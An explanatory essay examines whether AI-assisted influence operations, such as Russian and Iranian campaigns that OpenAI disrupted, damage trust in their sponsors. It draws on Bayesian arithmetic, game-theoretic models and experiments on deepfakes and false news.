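# Do AI-driven influence operations erode trust in the institutions that run them?

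## Influence operations, their sponsors and the kinds of trust at stake

An influence operation is an organised effort to change what an audience believes or does, usually one that hides who is behind it or misleads people about the facts. The institution that runs or pays for it is its sponsor. Researchers write most about states, but parties and private firms run operations too. In the past few years sponsors have begun using generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio and video on request. Synthetic media are text, images, audio or video made or altered with AI. A deepfake is synthetic media that falsely shows a real person or event, such as a fake recording of a consul insulting the country where he serves.

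Sponsors of influence operations often need the public to believe them on other matters. A government that forges a recording one month may need its public to believe a flood warning the next, and a party that fakes a picture of its opponent still wants voters to believe its promises. Adding to the supply of fakes may therefore damage a sponsor's own credibility, but the sponsor usually hides, so people who feel cheated may blame somebody else, or nobody. Those who learn the truth may have distrusted the sponsor already, or may think the lie served a good cause. A government with a bad record might prefer a public that believes nothing, because such a public will not believe true evidence against it either.

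### Sponsors and audiences

A sponsor could lose the trust of three groups. The target audience is the people an operation aims at, the home audience is the sponsor's own public, and third parties are everyone else who learns of the operation. If Russian operators plant a story in Bolivia, the Bolivians who hear it are the target audience, Russians are the home audience, and a Canadian who reads about the operation is a third party. A Bolivian who realizes the story was planted cannot vote against the Kremlin, and few Russians are likely to hear of the operation.

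OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert influence operations as "deceptive attempts to manipulate public opinion or influence political outcomes" by people who conceal their identity or intentions. Authoritarian states are not their only sponsors. In *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching*, Orr Bueno (2026) described the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a fake American think tank set up by a marketing firm working for the Israeli government. The institute published more than 100 unsigned reports in little more than a week, apparently so that search engines and AI assistants would pick them up. *Channeling Augustus*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) as a future tool for offensive information operations.

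Governments also post altered media openly. EBU Spotlight's *'Slopaganda'*, from the European Broadcasting Union, describes how Iran's embassies used AI-made memes to mock Donald Trump, and the White House has posted an altered photograph. People can see who sponsored such a post but may not know that the picture is false, though they may never have taken a meme for real. A state can use open and covert methods at the same time. Tuquero (2026), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reported that during the US-Israeli war on Iran the Iranian side released AI imagery through state-affiliated channels while also running inauthentic social media accounts.

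Party campaigns differ because a party's target audience is its home audience. Tucker (2023), in *Generative AI in Political Advertising*, advised American campaigns to watch both the risks and the opportunities of using generative AI on voters. Voters who feel cheated can vote against the party at the next election, so a loss of trust should hurt parties sooner than other sponsors, provided that voters know who the sponsor is, which they may not. Tom's Hardware reported that The Wire by Acutus, a news site with links to an OpenAI-connected super PAC (an American committee that can raise unlimited political money), used an automated system that drafted 94 articles and sent bots under invented bylines to collect quotations from real people.

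### Two false fronts

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* provides a current example of covert foreign influence operations. The company published it on 8 October 2026 after banning two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, one from Russia and one from Iran.

OpenAI named the Russian operation "Dark Clark" after Mia Clark, the invented head of the Social Research Center. The center presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. It recruited local people who did research in good faith, apparently unaware that they were working for Russians. Most of what the center published was the recruits' own work.

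The operators also spread fake audio of the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, they released another fake clip, in which a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to declare an emergency and cut off the water to La Paz. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that the Bolivian government denied the claim. The operators used ChatGPT to draft forged "leaked" documents and scripts for recordings.

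NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) traces the spread of the operation's furthest-reaching fake, an email. In their internal reports, the operators claimed to have posed as a regional education authority in Peru and told schools to hold events on Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whom many Poles revile because his movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. A Polish news report on it followed, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then proposed barring entry to people who profess support for Bandera. None of this required a deepfake. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write progress reports for their superiors, and less often to generate fake material. They also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so their claims of success deserve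 little weight without outside reporting to support them.

The Iranian operation "Bogus Bylines" used ChatGPT to polish long articles, mostly about the war with the United States, and to write pitches to editors under the names of seven fake journalists. Its operators placed almost 100 articles with roughly a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. They also produced batches of social media comments, which hardly anyone answered or liked.

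OpenAI graded both operations on the Breakout Scale, a six-level measure of how far an operation's material spreads. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) lists Category 5 for the Russian operation, 4 for the Iranian articles and 2 for the Iranian comments. The Russian rating was the highest OpenAI had given. None of the first five operations the company reported, in May 2024, had scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024).

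The rise from 2 to 5 is a poor measure of what AI has done for propaganda. The sample is the 30 covert operations that OpenAI had reported in two and a half years, all run by people who chose to use its models, and one Polish politician's reaction contributed heavily to the top score. A 5 also does not show that anyone changed their mind, because a politician who responds to a story raises its rating whether or not any reader believed it.

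### What AI changes

In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), a team from Georgetown University, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory predicted that language models would draw in more actors, make campaigns larger and cheaper, and make their content more persuasive and harder to detect.

The clearest evidence on volume comes from *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025), which studied a propaganda website with ties to Russia before and after it adopted generative AI. With the new tools, the site produced more disinformation, and the breadth of what it published shifted over the same period. In a survey experiment, people judged articles from both periods, and the AI-assisted articles were as persuasive as the earlier ones.

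This is one site, and operators who adopt a new tool may change their budget or staff at the same time, so the comparison over time cannot show that AI caused the whole increase. The survey is stronger evidence because it tested the articles themselves. It found that quality held up while quantity grew, which is a modest result but still good value for a sponsor.

An older experiment pointed the same way. Stanford HAI's *How Persuasive is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (2024) summarises a test of GPT-3, a language model now several generations out of date, on 8,221 American respondents. The researchers took six English-language articles from covert campaigns that originated in Russia or Iran and summarised each as a claim, for instance that Western sanctions had caused a shortage of medical supplies in Syria. They then had GPT-3 write three articles on each topic, giving it three unrelated propaganda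 pieces as a guide to style and a sentence or two from the original for substance. Each respondent rated four of the claims before reading anything, then read an article on each of the other two topics and rated those claims. The persuasive effect was the difference in ratings between readers and non-readers. GPT-3's articles were nearly as persuasive as the originals, and they matched or exceeded the originals when a person edited the prompts and picked the best output.

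Influence operations looked cruder in practice than in the survey panel. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a review of well-documented operations for Graphika, a company that maps social networks, found that speed and scale had gone up, but quality stayed low and few real users engaged. One operation, CopyCop, set up more than 200 websites in 2025, some with stray AI prompts in their headlines. Another, called Falsos Amigos, reworked articles from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN into several languages to disguise their origin, but left the CGTN logo in some of the pictures.

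In *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, Brandt examined the International Burke Institute, a Russian-run front that OpenAI uncovered in August 2026. Brandt noted that AI had let its operators post in several languages without the mistakes that used to give campaigns away. The institute's website still contained such mistakes. One article, which OpenAI's models had not written, referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for traffic light. Darren Linvill, co-director of the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University and one of Wack's co-authors, told NPR that a few years earlier an Iranian operation would have struggled far more to write English that real outlets would print.

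Campaigns that are more automated have also begun to appear. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) cites US officials and security researchers who said that groups in Iran, China and Israel had used hundreds of AI agents to open fake accounts and fill them with posts, with little human involvement. The reporters called the results crude.

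AI can also spread someone else's fake further. In October 2026 a video, probably AI-generated, falsely accused James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas, of misconduct. It drew more than 850,000 views in a day before X suspended the account. The next morning Google's and Microsoft's chatbots were repeating the accusation, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Researchers tied the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group. Someone who gets the claim from a chatbot has even less reason to suspect Russia than someone who sees the post.

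DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that generative AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but regards their effect on public opinion as an open question. Laboratory evidence suggests the effect could be large. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites a June 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute, covering nearly 20,000 conversations, in which AI models shifted people's views on policy about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. Yet he finds no evidence of comparable persuasion outside the laboratory. The two findings are compatible because volunteers in a study read the whole message and stay for the conversation, while most propaganda gets less attention.

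### What a fall in trust could mean

Researchers who ask whether fakes "erode trust" measure different things. Some measure whether people believe a particular item. Others measure trust in news or in a government. This is institutional trust, a person's stated confidence in a body such as a ministry, a newspaper or a health service. A third group studies behaviour, meaning what people search for, share, buy or vote for.

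A woman in La Paz who hears the clip about the water may believe it and fill the bath, then stop believing it when she sees the government's denial. Her belief in one item has fallen, which is healthy. Her trust in the station that ran the clip may drop, or it may rise if the station corrected itself promptly. Her trust in the Bolivian government could go either way, depending on whether she finds the denial convincing, but it also depends on the price of food and how she voted, and one clip will seldom outweigh those. Researchers call it spillover when a fake changes trust in something it was not about.

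Unless she learns that Russia made the clip, none of these changes affects her trust in Russia, however much she comes to doubt her radio or her government. The institutions at risk are those the operators impersonated or used: the water company, the Peruvian education authority, and the editors who published articles under the names of invented journalists. Studies that find lower trust in news after people see deepfakes are therefore evidence of harm, but not yet of harm to the sponsor.

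Belief in items also needs to be broken down, because a person may come to doubt only false stories, which improves her discernment (the gap between her belief in true items and in false ones), or to doubt everything, which is general scepticism.

People's actions don't always match their beliefs or the trust they express. The woman in La Paz might fill the bath even if she thinks the clip is probably nonsense, since water costs little and a dry tap is a misery. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) introduces research by Linvill and his Clemson colleagues that followed fabricated Storm-1516 stories about Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelenskyy from social media into Google searches. On this view, Russian operations now aim to change what people talk about and rarely try to change what they believe. Someone may search for a rumour because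 she doubts it, and the operators will still have got what they wanted. Conversely, a man who tells a pollster that he has no confidence in the government may still pay his taxes and obey its flood warnings.

### From a fake to a change in trust

An operation can affect trust at several points. The first is exposure, which here means people seeing the content, not the operation being found out. Next come warnings, which are any messages telling people that fakes exist or are common, from a classroom tip or a quiz to a news story. Discovery is when the operation becomes publicly known as an operation, and attribution is when its sponsor is publicly named. After that, people may change their view of the sponsor.

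Trust can shift at any of these points, and different institutions stand to lose it at each. Exposure and warnings can make people doubt the news or their own government even if they have not heard of any sponsor. After discovery, people know that someone deceived them. They can blame the right party only after attribution, unless the sponsor posted under its own name or they had already guessed who it was. Warnings do not have to follow exposure, since many people have heard about deepfakes but never knowingly seen one.

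Many operations never get as far as attribution. In the Russian case AI helped with discovery, because the operators had typed their internal reports into a service whose owner was looking for such operators. Linvill told NPR that the shortcut "helped get them caught". This runs against the 2023 forecast that language models would make operations harder to find, though that advantage may not last. The agents that Frenkel and colleagues describe ran on freely downloadable Chinese models, and an operator who runs such a model on his own machines has no provider reading his prompts. Government capacity to look for operations has also shrunk, at least in the United States. DiResta (2026), in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, writes that the United States has dismantled counter-disinformation infrastructure, including the State Department's Global Engagement Center.

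Identifying the sponsor is harder still. OpenAI traced the Latin American operation to Russia and noted signs of a connection to Politology, a reported successor to the late Yevgeny Prigozhin's influence operations, but did not name an agency. It thought the Iranian operation looked like the work of a commercial contractor, which it could not identify. Hiring a contractor makes a state harder to link to an operation. A sponsor that investigators name can still deny involvement, and the public then has to decide whom to believe. The International Burke Institute responded to OpenAI's August report with an angry, unsigned statement, and its website stayed up.

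The October report contains almost no evidence for the last step. To show impact, OpenAI cites articles, follower counts, fact-checks and official denials. These show that the fakes spread, but cannot show whether an Ecuadorian who learns who forged the consul's voice thinks any less of Russia.

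## How fabricated messages can lower belief in true ones

A listener who cannot check a message has to guess how likely it is that the sender made it up. If she learns that fabrication has become common, she should believe every unchecked message a little less, including the true ones. *The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026) argues that as synthetic media spread, societies may rationally discount digital evidence altogether. The paper does not measure anyone's trust, but the mechanism is sound, and a short calculation can show how large the effect could be.

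### The arithmetic of doubt

Suppose a listener thinks it 50% likely that a bridge is closed. Honest senders correctly report whether it is closed. Fabricators write a share q of all messages and always report it closed. The listener gets one message that the bridge is closed, and she can't tell who sent it.

If the bridge is closed, every message reports it closed. If it is open, only the fabricators' messages do, and they make up a share q of the total. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, puts the probability that the bridge is closed at 1/(1+q) once she reads such a message. She can be certain when q is zero, but should be only 95% sure when q is 5% and 71% sure when q is 40%. In that last case, lies told to other people leave her with a 29% doubt even if the sender is honest and the bridge really is closed. She could still fully believe a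 message that the bridge is open, since no fabricator in this example would send one.

Assuming that the listener starts at 50% favors the sender. If the listener thought the claim had probability π beforehand, the formula becomes π/(π + (1 − π)q), and fabricated messages lower belief in surprising claims far more.

| Fabricators' share of messages (q) | Claim 50% likely beforehand | Claim 10% likely beforehand | Claim 1% likely beforehand |
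|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 85% | 34% |
| 5% | 95% | 69% | 17% |
| 20% | 83% | 36% | 5% |
| 40% | 71% | 22% | 2% |

An announcement that a dam is about to burst belongs in the right-hand column. People seldom need to trust an institution to accept something they already half believe, so fabrication most reduces belief in the messages that depend most on the institution's credibility.

Repeated messages should raise a listener's belief only if they come from separate senders. With q at 40%, two independent messages that the bridge is closed bring her to 86%. If one operator sent both, she should stay at the 71% she reached after the first, because the second adds no evidence. An operator with a few hundred AI-run accounts can send any number of these repeats. Once people know this, ten honest witnesses on social media are less convincing than they used to be.

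### The sponsor's own channel

So far the listener has treated all senders alike. Suppose instead that she can tell the sponsor's official channel, such as a ministry's press office, from everything else she reads. The press office then has its own q. If she thinks it fabricates 2% of its messages, a claim she had considered 50% likely becomes 98% likely to her once the press office makes it, however many fakes circulate elsewhere.

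A ministry can therefore fill social media with fabrications through hidden accounts while belief in its press office's messages stays at 98%. It may even gain by comparison, because belief in the anonymous messages drops to 71%, and in some economic models such doubt raises demand for the outlets people still trust.

A listener has reason to doubt the sponsor's own statements more only after the operation is discovered and traced to it. Suppose her estimate of q, the chance that the sponsor would make a given claim if it were false, then rises from 2% to 20%. Her belief in a press office claim that she had considered as likely true as not would fall from 98% to 83%. Her belief in a warning of something she had thought 1% likely would fall from 34% to 5%.

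This separation can break down in two ways. Forgers can imitate the official channel, as the Russian operators said they did with the Peruvian education authority. A head teacher who learns of such a forgery has reason to doubt the authority's next email. Listeners may also treat lies told through fake accounts as evidence about the press office's honesty. But someone might reasonably think that her government lies to foreigners about wars and tells her the truth about floods, and Bayes' rule does not determine whether she is right.

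### Why a sponsor goes ahead anyway

A simple inequality shows why a sponsor might run an operation that costs far more than it gains. It is an illustration made up for this question, with invented numbers, and comes from no published model. Let B be the sponsor's gain. Let L be the credibility that everybody who sends messages loses between them, including newspapers, ministries and ordinary witnesses, and let s be the share of that loss that falls on the sponsor. Let p be the probability that investigators discover the operation and name the sponsor, and R the reputational loss if they do. The sponsor comes out ahead when

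B > sL + pR

Suppose an influence operation would bring its sponsor a benefit of 10 but cause a general loss of credibility worth 50, a tenth of which falls on the sponsor. The sponsor also faces a 20% chance of losing 20 through damage to its reputation. Its expected loss is 9, made up of 5 from the lost credibility and 4 from the risk to its reputation. This is less than the benefit, so it goes ahead, although the total expected loss is 54, of which 45 falls on others. Pollution works the same way, because a polluter bears only part of the harm from dirtier air.

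If ten such sponsors all go ahead and share the whole general loss of 500 equally, each gains 10, bears 50 of the loss, and expects to lose another 4 in reputation. Each ends up 44 worse off than if all ten had abstained. Yet whatever the other nine do, each is still better off by 1 for acting, because its own action adds only 5 to its share of the loss.

In this example, the sponsor would stop if p rose above 25% or if its own share of the damage rose above 12%. A foreign state meddling far from home has a share close to zero, so it risks only its reputation, which may already be poor. A party that deceives its own voters has a larger share because it lives among the people whose trust it damages. AI probably raises B by cutting the cost of an operation. It could raise or lower p, depending on whether the operators use a monitored service. If a sponsor wants the public to dismiss true evidence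 against it (the liar's dividend), part of L is a benefit to it, which makes the inequality even easier to satisfy.

### What published models add

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) describes a head of state who wants a firm to invest and commissions a report on the economy from the central bank. The firm starts out thinking it 50% likely that the economy is good. Sometimes the leader interferes and the bank publishes whatever suits her. The firm knows how often this happens but cannot tell whether it happened this time. If she interferes with a share q of reports and the bank otherwise tells the whole truth, a good report raises the firm's belief that the economy is good to 1/(1+q), which is 75% when q is one third.

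In the paper's example, the firm makes a large investment, worth 2 to the leader, only if it is at least 75% sure. Otherwise it makes a small one, worth 1, or none. With a fully independent bank, the leader can get 3/2 on average, and with interference in a third of reports she still gets 4/3. If interference is slightly more common than that, no report can persuade the firm to make a large investment, and she can get at most 1. A sponsor watching its credibility decline might see little harm for a long time and then a great deal at once.

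In the same example, the firm can be better off when the bank is less independent. When the bank is fully independent, the leader commissions a deliberately vague report, and the firm's expected profit is 1/4, the same as with no report. When she can interfere with a third of reports, nobody will believe a vague one, so she has to commission a fully revealing one, and the firm's expected profit rises to 1/3. Some suspicion can therefore force a known sender to be more informative, but it is hard to see how it would have that effect on a sender who hides.

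Gehlbach, Vorobyev and Shirikov, in *A Model of Censorship and Propaganda*, assume that propaganda must be believed to work, and they find that access to outside information tightens this constraint. Little focuses more on why governments lie to people who know they are lying. Little (2017), in *Propaganda and credulity*, models a government that inflates the public evidence of its performance without some citizens realizing it. Citizens want to support a government that performs well and to do what other citizens do. Informed citizens recognize the exaggeration but know that credulous ones do not, so they partly go along with them. If a quarter of citizens are wholly credulous and everyone puts three quarters of the weight on matching others, the informed act as though they believed about 43% of the exaggeration. When only conformity matters, they act exactly like the credulous.

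Little also finds that the government tends to use more propaganda when citizens respond to it less. In *Fake News, Propaganda, and Lies Can Be Pervasive*, Little explains how a sender can get trapped into using propaganda that people discount. Suppose a spokesman always adds 3 points when he rates his leader out of 10, and the audience always subtracts 3, so nobody is fooled. If he gives an honest rating one day, the audience still subtracts 3 and thinks the leader is worse than he is, so the spokesman has to keep lying to avoid lowering their opinion of him.

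In all of these models, an audience that knows a sender's motives discounts what he says, which leaves him worse off. The models differ on whether discounting protects the audience. It protects the firm in Lipnowski and colleagues' model, but Little's informed citizens still end up cheering along with everybody else. In all of them the audience can identify the sender, whereas a covert operation hides who the sender is.

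### Discernment and general scepticism

The listener in the bridge example could not tell honest messages from fabricated ones, so she doubted both equally. Real readers have clues, such as an odd source or a story too good to be true. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate readers' skill with these clues from their general readiness to believe. In this theory, a reader finds each item more or less plausible and believes those that pass some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is how much more plausible true items seem to her than false ones, and it measures her discernment. Response bias, written c, is where she sets the threshold, and a general sceptic sets it high. *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 256,337 judgements that 11,561 Americans made across 31 experiments, separates sensitivity from response bias in this way.

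Suppose that before a campaign against fakes, readers believe 70% of true headlines and 40% of false ones, and afterwards they believe 60% and 30%. An evaluator who tested only false headlines would report a success, because belief in them fell by a quarter. But readers are no better at telling true headlines from false ones, since the gap is still 30 points and d′ is still 0.78. They have become more skeptical of both kinds, which raises c from −0.14 to +0.14.

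AI could lower d′ by making fakes more realistic and so harder to tell from true messages. It could also make fakes, or talk about them, more common, which would give people reason to raise the threshold, as the Bayesian listener did when q went up.

The largest body of evidence on how well people tell true news from false comes from *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025). It pools 67 articles in which 194,438 participants from 40 countries rated the accuracy of real-world news items, some true and some that fact-checkers had found false. People rated true news as much more accurate than false news, by 1.12 standard deviations. They were also somewhat better at recognising false news as false than true news as true, by 0.32 standard deviations. Where individual ratings were available, about 80% of people rated true items as more accurate than false ones overall,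 and 59% doubted true news more than they believed false news.

They illustrate why a lean toward doubt or belief matters with two imaginary studies. Participants in the first believe 50% of true news and 20% of false news, while those in the second believe 80% and 50%. Discernment, the gap between the two rates, is 30 points in both. If each group judged 100 stories, 95 of them true, the first would wrongly reject 47.5 true stories and accept 1 false one, for 48.5 mistakes. The second would make 21.5. The groups would make the same number of mistakes only if half of all stories were false.

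Pfänder and Altay point out that people read much more true news than false news, so wrongly rejecting true news may reduce the accuracy of their beliefs more than wrongly accepting false news. If 95 of every 100 stories are true, a general rise in doubt prevents 19 true beliefs for every false one. That might still be worthwhile if the false story would have led someone to refuse a vaccine, but for most stories it isn't.

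The finding that people lean towards doubt is less secure than the finding that they can tell true from false. Most of the studies took their false items from fact-checking sites, which pick out claims that somebody has already found suspicious. In three papers the researchers instead collected fresh headlines automatically, and the participants, all in the United States, were worse at telling true from false and leaned towards belief. Being asked to judge accuracy may also have made participants more careful than they are when scrolling. Since most of the items were ordinary headlines, the results are a poor guide to how people respond to a cloned voice.

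### How real audiences depart from the model

Nobody knows q, so people estimate it from news coverage, warnings and what their friends tell them. Those who guess too low will believe fakes, which Ferrara calls credulity, and those who guess too high will reject the truth, which Ferrara calls cynicism. An operation that nobody discovers raises the real q without changing people's estimates, so it deceives them without making them more sceptical. A clumsy operation that fooled no one can still make people doubt true messages if it gets enough coverage. Much of the loss of trust described in the arithmetic therefore depends on publicity.

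People also revise their beliefs less readily than Bayes' rule requires. In *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated*, Cefala, Kartal and colleagues (2026) quizzed people in Austria, Germany and the UK about immigration, climate change, inequality and science. They then repeated the quiz while showing each person an informative but not always correct report on the right answer. People seldom changed their answers, especially when the report contradicted an answer that suited their views. Those who overrated their own performance learned less.

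Education did not reliably help. On the science questions, more educated respondents were more inclined to answer in line with their opinions.

Little cites laboratory evidence that points to the opposite failing, in which subjects tend to believe what others tell them even when those others have an obvious reason to lie. A public that is slow to revise its views and quick to take people at their word would lose trust in true messages more slowly than the arithmetic implies. It would also be slow to regain that trust.

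Partisanship is a bigger problem for the model, because it leads different listeners to assign the same sender a different q. Pfänder and Altay found that people tell true stories from false ones about equally well whichever side a story favours, but are more sceptical of stories that favour the other side. Participants leaned towards doubting those stories by 0.58 standard deviations, but showed no such lean with stories that suited their own politics, and if anything leaned slightly towards believing them. Fakes might therefore make people doubt their opponents' true messages long before they doubt their own side's.

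Survey answers may overstate the difference between partisans' beliefs. Little describes a survey in which researchers showed Americans photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's and Donald Trump's inaugurations, one obviously larger, and asked which had more people. About 15% of Trump voters picked the smaller crowd. Presumably they could see which was larger and answered as they did to support Trump. When researchers pay for correct answers, the gap between partisans shrinks substantially. People who say they have lost trust in a government may likewise be partly expressing opposition to it.

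Cefala and colleagues found that among people who trusted institutions more, personal views distorted answers less. If trust causes this, an institution that loses trust will also find it harder to persuade people with its corrections. But the survey cannot rule out that fair-minded people are more trusting to begin with.

If a sponsor has loyal supporters, being caught may not make them expect more fabrication from it. Shirikov (2023) found that Russians who back the regime trust state media more than independent outlets, and that propaganda can build trust in the outlet that carries it by affirming what people already believe. A fabrication that pleases supporters could raise the sponsor's standing with them while lowering it with others.

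## What experiments find when people see fakes

In experiments, people see a fake clip, photograph or headline and then answer questions about whom they trust. They don't know how much of what they read is fabricated, although calculations of how much fakes should make people doubt assume that they do. Their trust sometimes falls, usually by a little. Which institution loses trust seems to depend on whether they believed the fake and whether anyone told them the truth afterwards.

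### Unsure more often than fooled

The first experiment on political deepfakes took place in Britain. In *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) used an educational video about the technology that BuzzFeed made in 2018. In the video, a synthetic Barack Obama insults Donald Trump, and then the screen splits to show the actor Jordan Peele supplying the voice. Vaccari and Chadwick randomly assigned 2,005 people from a commercial survey panel to watch a four-second clip containing only the insult, a 26-second clip that stopped before the reveal, or the full 70-second video.

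Everyone then said whether Obama had ever called Trump that name, and how far they trusted the political news they saw on social media.

| Cut | Believed Obama had said it | Didn't know | Average trust score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds, no reveal | 14.9% | 35.1% | 0.673 |
| 26 seconds, no reveal | 16.4% | 36.9% | 0.711 |
| Full video with reveal | 16.9% | 27.5% | 0.707 |

Removing the part of the video that shows Peele doing the voice did not fool more viewers. About one in six believed the insult was real whether or not they saw that part, but more were unsure when it was removed.

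Vaccari and Chadwick then estimated the effect on trust in two steps. Watching a version without the reveal made viewers about 8.5 percentage points more likely to be unsure. Unsure viewers scored 0.175 points lower on trust in social media news than other viewers who had trusted it equally beforehand. Multiplying the two gives an average loss of 0.015 points, on a score that averaged about 0.7.

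Vaccari and Chadwick randomly assigned viewers to different cuts of the video, so the experiment shows that the video itself affected how unsure they were. The link between uncertainty and lower trust is a correlation, because viewers were not randomly assigned to be unsure. The unsure viewers had not been less trusting before the video, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation. Others remain. For example, someone bored or irritated by the survey may answer "don't know" to one question and give low ratings in the next.

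The comparison in the last column of the table is fully randomised, and the three groups differ by no more than chance would produce. Vaccari and Chadwick had not predicted a direct effect, and an indirect effect can exist without one, but an average loss of 0.015 points would matter to a broadcaster only if it built up over many fakes. Every group also saw a deepfake, so the experiment only compares a fake with the reveal to a fake without it. The results could equally mean that the reveal slightly raises trust.

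People have often drawn broader conclusions from the study than it supports. When the Washington Post ran a summary by the two researchers, its editors changed the headline, and Chadwick wrote that the new one "somewhat misrepresents our findings". The summary on Good Authority, a political science site, limits its claims to news on social media, though it also warns of a spiral in which uncertainty leads to distrust, distrust leads to cynicism, and cynics become careless about what they share. The experiment tested only the beginning of that spiral.

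### A bridge that never fell

The Obama clips could not discredit a British institution, but Ahmed, Masood and colleagues (2025), in *False failures, real distrust*, used a fake that might discredit a government. In June 2023 they recruited 303 Americans and 310 Singaporeans and showed some of them, at random, a social media post with an AI-generated photograph of a collapsed bridge, set in Detroit for the Americans and in the west of Singapore for the Singaporeans. The control groups saw no post. Everyone then rated the statement "I do not trust the government to do the right thing" from 1 to 5.

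Distrust averaged 3.48 among Americans who saw the picture and 3.19 among those who did not. The difference is small, at 0.24 standard deviations, and chance alone would produce one this large about one time in 25. In Singapore, the averages were nearly the same, at 2.46 and 2.51.

Ahmed and colleagues suggest that Singapore might differ because its citizens trusted their government more to begin with, its infrastructure seldom fails, and the country is so small that many people would know whether a bridge had collapsed. These explanations are plausible, but the difference between the countries may be due to chance. They did not test whether the effect was larger in one country than in the other. Going by their published averages and test statistics, a gap at least this wide would appear a little under one time in ten even if the picture had the same effect in both countries.

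Education seemed to protect Americans from the picture's effect. Among those who saw it, the more educated expressed less distrust, while in the control group education made no reliable difference. In the fitted model, the effect disappears at about one standard deviation above average education. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that schools should teach media literacy. That may be right, but they tested education only after finding that scores on a test of reflective reasoning made no difference, and the result is of borderline statistical significance. It needs to be replicated before schools base a curriculum on it.

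A more basic problem is that the control group saw nothing. A genuine photograph of a collapsed bridge would presumably lower trust in the government too, and with good reason, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a fake from the effect of bad news. Ahmed and colleagues also did not check whether people thought the picture was real. If most did, the Americans' distrust came from believing the fake. In Britain, by contrast, the viewers who trusted social media news less were those who could not decide whether what they saw was real.

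The operators who released the false clip about La Paz's water presumably hoped for a result like the American one, with people losing trust in the Bolivian government.

### Learning that you were fooled

Neither experiment examined people who believe a fake and then discover their mistake. *After Deception* (Weikmann, Greber and Nikolaou, 2024) did, with 951 people in Germany. Each participant heard or watched one item, either a deepfake or an authentic recording, as audio, ordinary video or 360-degree video. The researchers collected ratings, told the people given a deepfake that it was one, and collected the ratings again. The plan preregistered in *On being fooled* (Greber, Weikmann and Nikolaou, 2022) covered the credibility of the item, the credibility of that kind of recording in general, and people's confidence that they could tell real recordings from fake ones.

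After people learned that the material was fake, media credibility fell by a similar amount in all three formats. It did not fall among people who had seen authentic material. A faked voice did about as much harm as a faked video and is cheaper to make.

People should trust an item less once they know it is fake. The worry is that they also come to trust recordings in general less. That reaction is not unreasonable, since someone who has just been fooled has learned that she cannot rely on her own eyes and ears, and the Bayesian listener would raise her estimate of q for the same reason. Confidence in telling real from fake also shifted among people who had seen only authentic items, perhaps because being asked whether a recording might be fake is enough to make people less sure of themselves.

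Learning that the item was fake was associated with less uncertainty in Britain and less credibility in Germany. The two findings are easy to reconcile because the studies differed in timing and comparison. British viewers saw Peele appear on screen before the video ended, and the researchers compared them with people who had not been told it was fake. The German participants had already given a rating when they learned that the item was false, and the researchers compared their ratings before and after. People who answer the same questions twice, with a disclosure in between, may also guess which way the researchers expect their answers to move. The control group only partly guards against this, because its members had not been deceived.

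For influence operations, the German design comes closest to discovery without attribution, and what people mark down is the medium.

### Many fakes among true stories

An experiment that shows people a single fake can't test what happens as fakes become more common. *Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust* (Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian, 2024) came closest to varying q directly. In its two online experiments, 2,735 Americans each rated the accuracy of about 18 true and false headlines. Depending on the group, 17% to 83% of the headlines were false, or about 3 to 15 of them.

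People who saw more false headlines reported less trust in the news. But they rated individual headlines as no more or less accurate than other people did, and they were no better or worse at telling true headlines from false ones. They also became more overconfident in their ability to tell the difference.

The Bayesian listener would have believed every headline less, including the true ones, because so many were fabricated. The participants reported less trust in "the news" but judged headlines as before. They may not have known how many of the headlines were false, since they had to work it out for themselves. Or the question about trust may have measured their opinion of the poor material they had just read, which need not affect what they think of their usual newspaper.

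In a 2023 draft of the paper, with the same number of participants, Altay and colleagues reported that a higher share of false headlines made people more likely to mistake true news for false. The published article reports no effect on how accurate people thought the headlines were. Both versions report a fall in stated trust, which makes it the safer finding.

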